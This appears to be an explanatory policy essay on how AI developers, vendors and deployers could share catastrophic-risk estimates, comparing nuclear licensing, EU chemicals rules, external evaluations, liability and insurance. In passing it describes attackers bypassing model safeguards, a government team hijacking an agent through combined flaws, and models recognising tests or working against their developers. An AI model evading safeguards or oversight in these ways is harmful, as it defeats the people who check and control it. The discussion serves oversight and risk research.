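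Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's answers. Businesses that handle sensitive material have reason to want this, but it leaves the developer unable to count attempts in that customer's traffic or check afterwards how many got past the safeguards. Suppose the developer's logs cover 70 per cent of traffic and show 14 serious attempts a year. Scaling up to all traffic gives 20, the figure in the worked example, but that estimate is right only if attempts are spread evenly across traffic. If half of all attempts go through accounts without logs, the true number is 28, and the expected loss is $14 million a year instead of $10 million.

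Deleting logs quickly can also make past incidents impossible to find. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the earliest one it found was about three months old. Anthropic could not have found that break-in if it had deleted those records after 30 days.

The electricity company can fill much of this gap, since it can log everything its own agent sends and receives. The developer could also keep a count of how often its filters block something, without storing the text. That count would leave out whatever the filters missed, so the developer would still need to test the filters or see a sample of real requests.

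When a third-party cloud hosts a model, the chance of getting past the safeguards on that service is uncertain. The developer may have measured 5 per cent on its own computers, while the host runs an older filter or the vendor has chosen a setting that turns a filter off. A dated record from the host of which model and filters were running would let the vendor check whether the developer's figure applied. The host may also be the only company that knows how to reach the vendor, in which case a warning from the developer has to go through the host.

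### How nuclear licensing divides the calculation

In nuclear power, one company can design a reactor for many possible sites and another can run it at a particular one. US rules specify what each must calculate and what the designer must hand over.

A designer that wants the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a standard design must describe its probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often chains of failures would cause an accident, and submit the results. *Contents of applications; technical information*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), also requires the designer to state the site conditions it assumed. The designer must also set "interface requirements" for the parts of the plant outside the certified design, which can include the structure that draws in cooling water. These requirements must be specific enough to verify through inspections,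 tests or analyses.

Under eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, the future operator must show that its site falls within the designer's assumptions and that the plant meets the interface requirements. In its own risk assessment, the operator must use the designer's assessment and update it for the site and any design changes.

In an invented example, a reactor designer assumes that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and that all its backups then fail one time in 100,000, which gives one accident from this cause every 2 million years. If the operator's site loses power once every five years, the operator changes only that number and gets one accident every 500,000 years. It doesn't need to re-examine the reactor's pumps, because it has the designer's figure for them. The electricity company could use a developer's safeguard figure in the same way.

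After licensing, a nuclear plant's operator must still have a risk assessment that covers both damage to the reactor core and the release of radioactive material before it first loads fuel, according to eCFR. It must maintain the assessment and upgrade it every four years until the plant closes.

Operators also report incidents to the NRC, usually within 60 days of discovery, or within hours if urgent. They have to report conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if no accident followed. Each report names the manufacturer and model number of every component that failed, so if one plant finds a flaw in a valve, operators of other plants that use the same valve can learn about it. The equivalent for the switching agent would be a near-miss report that named the model version, the vendor's software version and the host.

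These were the rules in mid-2026, and they may soon change. In July, the NRC proposed rewriting much of its licensing framework, and its chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commission's review around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A narrower rule that the NRC finalised in October lets companies reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. A vendor that relied on a frontier developer's tests could likewise list differences, such as new tools or longer tasks.

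The comparison between AI and nuclear power is weakest on data. Engineers have watched pumps and valves fail for decades, and this equipment doesn't try to evade safety checks. The rate at which people defeat a model's safeguards can rise suddenly when someone publishes a new method. Kierans and colleagues defend the comparison but accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear by contrast. Even with better data, nuclear regulators haven't relied on probabilities alone. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes risk assessment as largely complementary to the prescriptive requirements in the older licensing rules. In March 2026, the NRC approved a voluntary alternative that makes risk assessment central.

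Reactors also change far less often than AI models. A four-year cycle would be too slow for an agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months. And a power reactor has one main use, which the designer knows in advance, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a customer has connected it to circuit breakers.

A full set of documents also doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about them. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that critical safety problems persisted in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance procedures. An electricity company could likewise file the developer's list of untested conditions without checking whether its own agent encountered any of them.

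### How chemical suppliers set conditions of use

Chemical companies are more like frontier developers, because they have thousands of customers whose premises they never visit. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, suppliers of many hazardous substances send customers an exposure scenario with the safety data sheet. The scenario describes the conditions, such as the type of ventilation, under which the supplier has judged a use to be safe.

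The customer compares the supplier's conditions with its own. The European Chemicals Agency's *About Exposure Scenarios* lists four options for a customer whose conditions don't match: adopt the supplier's conditions, ask the supplier to cover its use, carry out its own assessment, or change its supplier, substance or process.

For its own assessment, the customer estimates exposure under its actual conditions and checks that it is below the limit for people or the environment, as ECHA's *About a Downstream User Chemical Safety Report (DU CSR)* sets out. Suppose the limit for a vapour is 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and the supplier assumed ventilation that removes 80 per cent of the vapour, leaving 4 milligrams. A workshop without ventilation would have 20 milligrams, twice the limit, so the customer would have to make changes before going ahead.

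The customer must also report to the agency before it starts or continues a use for which it needs its own assessment, under the rule reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Obligation for downstream users to report information*. The agency therefore learns about uses that the supplier didn't plan for.

Under Article 37 of REACH, a supplier that can't support a use because of the danger to health or the environment must give the customer and the agency its reasons in writing, according to reachonline.eu. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a vendor avoid the duty to share its evidence by clearly forbidding high-risk use. A REACH-style rule would at least make the vendor explain which dangers led it to forbid that use.

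For the switching agent, the developer's conditions might be that filters are on, an engineer approves every order and the agent reads no outside email. A company that wanted to remove the approval step would have to either keep it, persuade the developer or vendor to assess unsupervised use, make its own assessment, or buy a different product. If it made its own assessment, it would report the change first.

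This would be harder to run than REACH. Unlike a solvent, a model can change from one week to the next. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model the way a chemical supplier can list the main uses of a solvent, and most of the model's uses would need no assessment. The solvent customer can also measure vapour with an instrument and compare the reading with a limit, but no such instrument exists for the switching agent, and no authority has set an acceptable rate of blackouts caused by AI.

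REACH bases its exemption for small users on quantity, which wouldn't transfer well to AI either. A company that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year is exempt from the full assessment, though it must still consider the use and control the risk. The number of requests is a poorer guide to danger than tonnage. An agent that sends three switching orders a day could do more harm than a chatbot that answers a million questions about electricity bills. An exemption would work better if it depended on what the agent can access.

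### When the electricity company needs a new estimate

Under the nuclear rules, changes within a certified design go through one process and other changes go through another. The electricity company can likewise sort changes by the part of the system they affect, so that whoever knows that part recalculates the risk first.

| Change | Who recalculates first | What they recalculate | Who needs to know |
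|---|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permissions | Electricity company | Site defences and damage | Vendor, and the developer if the change breaks a condition of use |
| Approval step removed | Electricity company | Site defences | Vendor and developer |
| New relays, or a new hospital on the network | Electricity company | Site defences and damage | Usually nobody outside |
| New model version | Frontier developer, then vendor | Model's added help, safeguards, dangerous drafts | Electricity company, before the switch |
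| Further fine-tuning | Vendor | The same | Electricity company and developer |
| Move to a different host | Vendor, with the host | Whether the safeguards work there | Electricity company |
| Failed safeguard | Frontier developer | Chance of passing the safeguards | Every vendor and its customers, at once |
| More near misses than expected | Electricity company | Attempts or dangerous drafts | Vendor and developer |

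A small change in permissions can require many new simulations. If the company raises the number of breakers the agent can open from 40 to 100, the number of possible groups of three rises from 9,880 to 161,700. The company should run the new simulations before granting the access, while it can still decide not to.

A new model version is the most common trigger and could easily overwhelm a small company, because checking 100,000 archived drafts by hand would take one person about a year. If the company has already checked the old version's drafts, software can run both versions on the same situations and pick out the orders that differ. If 2 per cent differ, someone has to read 2,000 orders, which takes about 33 hours at a minute each. The company could insist on keeping the old version until this is done, if its contract with the vendor allows it.

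A failed safeguard leaves no time for this kind of preparation. Suppose a new trick raises the share of attempts that get through from 5 to 50 per cent, and the expected loss from $10 million to $100 million a year. If the electricity company learns of the trick and disconnects the agent from the breakers after ten days, the failure adds about $2.5 million to the expected loss. If it takes 60 days, the failure adds almost $15 million. Both figures assume that attackers try no more often than before, which is optimistic once a trick is public. The developer should therefore send a warning before it has measured the new failure rate, because the electricity company can act on knowing that the rate is much worse than 5 per cent and recalculate later.

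Small updates can add up without any one of them triggering a new estimate, so the company should compare each new version with the one it used for its last full estimate, rather than with the previous version. It should also recalculate on a set date even if nobody has reported a change, because a filter may have stopped working without anyone reporting it.

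## Who checks an estimate and who pays when it is wrong

Whoever recalculates a risk may profit from a low estimate. A frontier developer that rates its model's risk as low can release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. An electricity company that rates its switching agent's risk as low can stop paying an engineer to read every order. Either company could underestimate the risk without lying. In the worked example, multiplying five factors gave an expected loss of $10 million a year. If a hopeful analyst set each factor 20 per cent too low, the result would be $3.3 million.

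Competition can cause the same error even among unbiased analysts. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, a form of the winner's curse. Suppose five developers make honest estimates that are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. More often than not, the developer with the lowest estimate will put the risk at less than a third of its true level, and that developer will have the least reason to hold back.

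Direct evidence that AI companies bias their estimates is limited. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are one side's claims. Anthropic's conduct in August suggests the opposite, since it raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. Deployers publish hardly any estimates of catastrophic risk, so there is little to check for bias.

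Someone with no stake in the answer could check the estimate, but outsiders know less than the developer. Until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because a model may do its worst damage inside the developer before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

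Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for access. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst-case misuse of its gpt-oss models. Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the final paper and a confidential draft. METR had used those differences to discuss how OpenAI responded to its request for clearer capability thresholds. The review's conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence about whether OpenAI had listened. METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, so a developer could punish an unwelcome review by withdrawing either.

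### METR's review of one Anthropic argument

In March 2026, METR began reviewing the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also drew on its earlier review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, Anthropic had shared five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

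The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent, though only the 1 per cent estimate fits comfortably with a very low risk.

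The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule the dangerous level of ability in or out, and the main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

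After the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent and one had never directly answered the question. The Risk Report nevertheless said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had counted someone who never directly answered the question as not believing the model met the threshold.

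METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. AI that can't fully replace researchers might still write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Progress could then become dangerously fast without the full automation that Anthropic was trying to rule out. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

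METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. Some of the most persuasive evidence therefore came from use outside Anthropic and did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

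For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 per cent. METR later updated its review to leave out the miscounted answer and a smaller problem, because it expected Anthropic to correct them. It advises reading the original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed it without redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The review shows that an outsider with good access can find real faults in a developer's case, although the rating survived in this one. It doesn't show how often such faults lead to a wrong rating.

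### Who chooses the reviewers

Under its current policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusion. A heavily redacted report on a model just below that threshold doesn't require one. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi.

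The policy bars the reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review, and their managers, also may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers receive almost everything and have 30 days to comment. But they may get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, so their comments can arrive after the chief executive has approved it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were right. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would have the same limitation if auditors only compared a developer's conduct with its published policy.

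In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by embedding evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic has moved faster, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are clearly better than those of the spring review.

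Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to finance, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

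Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's business of helping many organisations put AI to use creates this conflict of interest, but it may also give Accenture more knowledge than METR has of sites like the electricity company's.

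OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this method, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them. The method makes it easy to recognise when a claim fails, but it can miss a danger that no claim covers.

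METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that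 only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it gives less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Government testers don't rely on a developer for income, but they still need its cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software for its user. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and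 succeeded in about half its attempts. Outsiders who know less than the developer can therefore still find flaws it missed and measure how often an attack using them succeeds.

The British institute measures what models can do. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That result would help estimate how much the model adds to an attacker's chances, but not how many attackers will try.

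| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Checks the developer's estimate or makes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Nearly the whole Risk Report | Checks Anthropic's |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | Publishes its own risk assessments |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Mostly checks particular claims and safeguards |
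| UK AI Security Institute | The British government runs it, and developers agree to take part | The models that developers provide | Makes its own measurements of ability |

An outsider can also assess several developers together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No developer could make this kind of comparison alone, but the report required all four to take part.

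All these reviewers look at developers. If the electricity company overrated its own defences, METR's team at Anthropic would have no occasion to notice.

### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives a company a reason to estimate risk accurately even if nobody checks its work. Economists who study accidents often recommend holding liable the party that can avoid the loss most cheaply, because it will then weigh the cost of precautions against the damage they prevent.

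Suppose the developer could halve the number of dangerous switching orders by spending $30 million a year on extra training. An electricity company could halve the number that reach its grid by putting a second engineer on each shift, for $1 million a year. If 100 companies use the agent, the training costs $300,000 per company and is cheaper than the second engineer. If only ten use it, the training costs $3 million per company and the second engineer is cheaper.

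Trout reports that studies of AI accidents tend to find that developers can prevent losses at the lowest cost. An organisation that uses a model can reduce harm by supervising it, but supervision prevents less harm when the model does more by itself or when the developer knows much more than the organisation about how the model behaves. For example, a controller who sees an order only after an agent has sent it can do little about a flaw in the agent's training.

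This argument assumes the agent's autonomy is fixed, but the electricity company decides whether to keep the approval step. In the earlier example, removing that step made blackouts 20 times as frequent. The company can avoid the loss from that decision far more cheaply than the developer can.

Trout proposes that frontier developers should have strict, exclusive and limited liability to third parties for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A developer would have to pay even if it had not been careless, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the amount. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and makes the risk easier to insure, but it weakens the electricity company's incentive to take care. If each site has an expected loss of $10 million a year and the developer's training halves it, hiring a second engineer for $1 million would prevent another $2.5 million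 in losses. A company that doesn't have to pay for its customers' losses might not hire one. The developer could charge such companies more, but only if it knew how they ran their control rooms.

### Losses larger than the company

A company can't pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" to the extent that its debts to victims would exceed its assets. In an invented example, a developer has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $500 billion:

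*0.005 × $2 billion + 0.0001 × $500 billion = $60 million a year*

If the developer has $20 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that in the larger disaster:

*0.005 × $2 billion + 0.0001 × $20 billion = $12 million a year*

Suppose a new safeguard costs $5 million a year and would halve the chance of the larger disaster. The table shows how much the safeguard would be worth to whoever had to pay.

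| Who pays | The most they would pay | Expected payment a year | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone able to cover everything | $500 billion | $60 million | $25 million |
| Developer with full insurance up to a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $30 million | $10 million |
| Developer with $20 billion and no insurance | $20 billion | $12 million | $1 million |
| Vendor with $50 million and no insurance | $50 million | $255,000 | $2,500 |

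The safeguard's value to society is five times its price, but the uninsured developer would lose $4 million a year by paying for it. The developer also has no financial reason to find out whether the larger disaster would cost $50 billion, $500 billion or $5 trillion, because any of these losses would bankrupt it. A $20 billion legal cap on liability would have the same effect on a much richer company's incentives.

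Trout still favours a cap, provided it is well above what developers could pay themselves and the law requires them to insure up to it. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. In the example, the insured developer would pay for the safeguard if its premium reflected the risk. Its insurer would have to estimate the risk to set that premium.

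### What insurers could add

An insurer would make its own estimate of the risk and would lose money if that estimate were too low. Nuclear insurers have worked this way for decades. Serious accidents are too rare to price from past claims, so these insurers model how an accident could happen and send specialist engineers to inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides third-party liability cover, shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the companies it insures.

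Power companies also insure one another through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practices. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. Few outside evaluators of AI have as much influence over the companies they examine.

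An AI insurer could demand evidence before offering cover, and a developer required to buy insurance could not simply refuse. An insurer that also covered electricity companies could combine the developer's figures on safeguards with each company's figures on its defences. Trout expects insurers to pool their money for such large risks, which would give one organisation a view across many developers and remove the fear that competitors might benefit from its research. Pooling would also remove the competition that keeps prices down, so he suggests regulating premiums or encouraging mutual insurers.

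Insuring a frontier developer would differ from the nuclear precedent. The nuclear insurers Trout describes mainly cover the power companies that run reactors, which are more like the electricity company than the developer. A nuclear insurer can inspect each of a limited number of sites, but a developer's insurer would have to judge a model running at thousands of places the insurer might never visit. The insurer could ask the developer to set conditions of use, but would have the same difficulty finding out who ignored them.

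Insurers also charge higher premiums when they are unsure of the risk. An insurer that expects to pay out $20 million a year might charge $60 million, and a customer who saw only the price could not tell how much of it was due to uncertainty rather than expected losses.

Shared flaws increase the amount of money an insurer must keep available. In the earlier case, each of 1,000 companies has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $5 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer with $100 million available can pay every claim in more than 99 per cent of years. If they all come from one shared flaw, the insurer needs $5 billion in the year the flaw appears.

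Trout bases his case for insurance on theory and the nuclear precedent, and he doesn't claim that insurance could fully replace regulation. For losses that no private insurer can cover, he points to government schemes like those for terrorism and nuclear accidents. But a government can't pay for a disaster that destroys it. Even for disasters the government would survive, if it covered all losses above $200 billion, neither the developer nor its insurer would have a financial reason to estimate losses beyond that point, so the government would have to.
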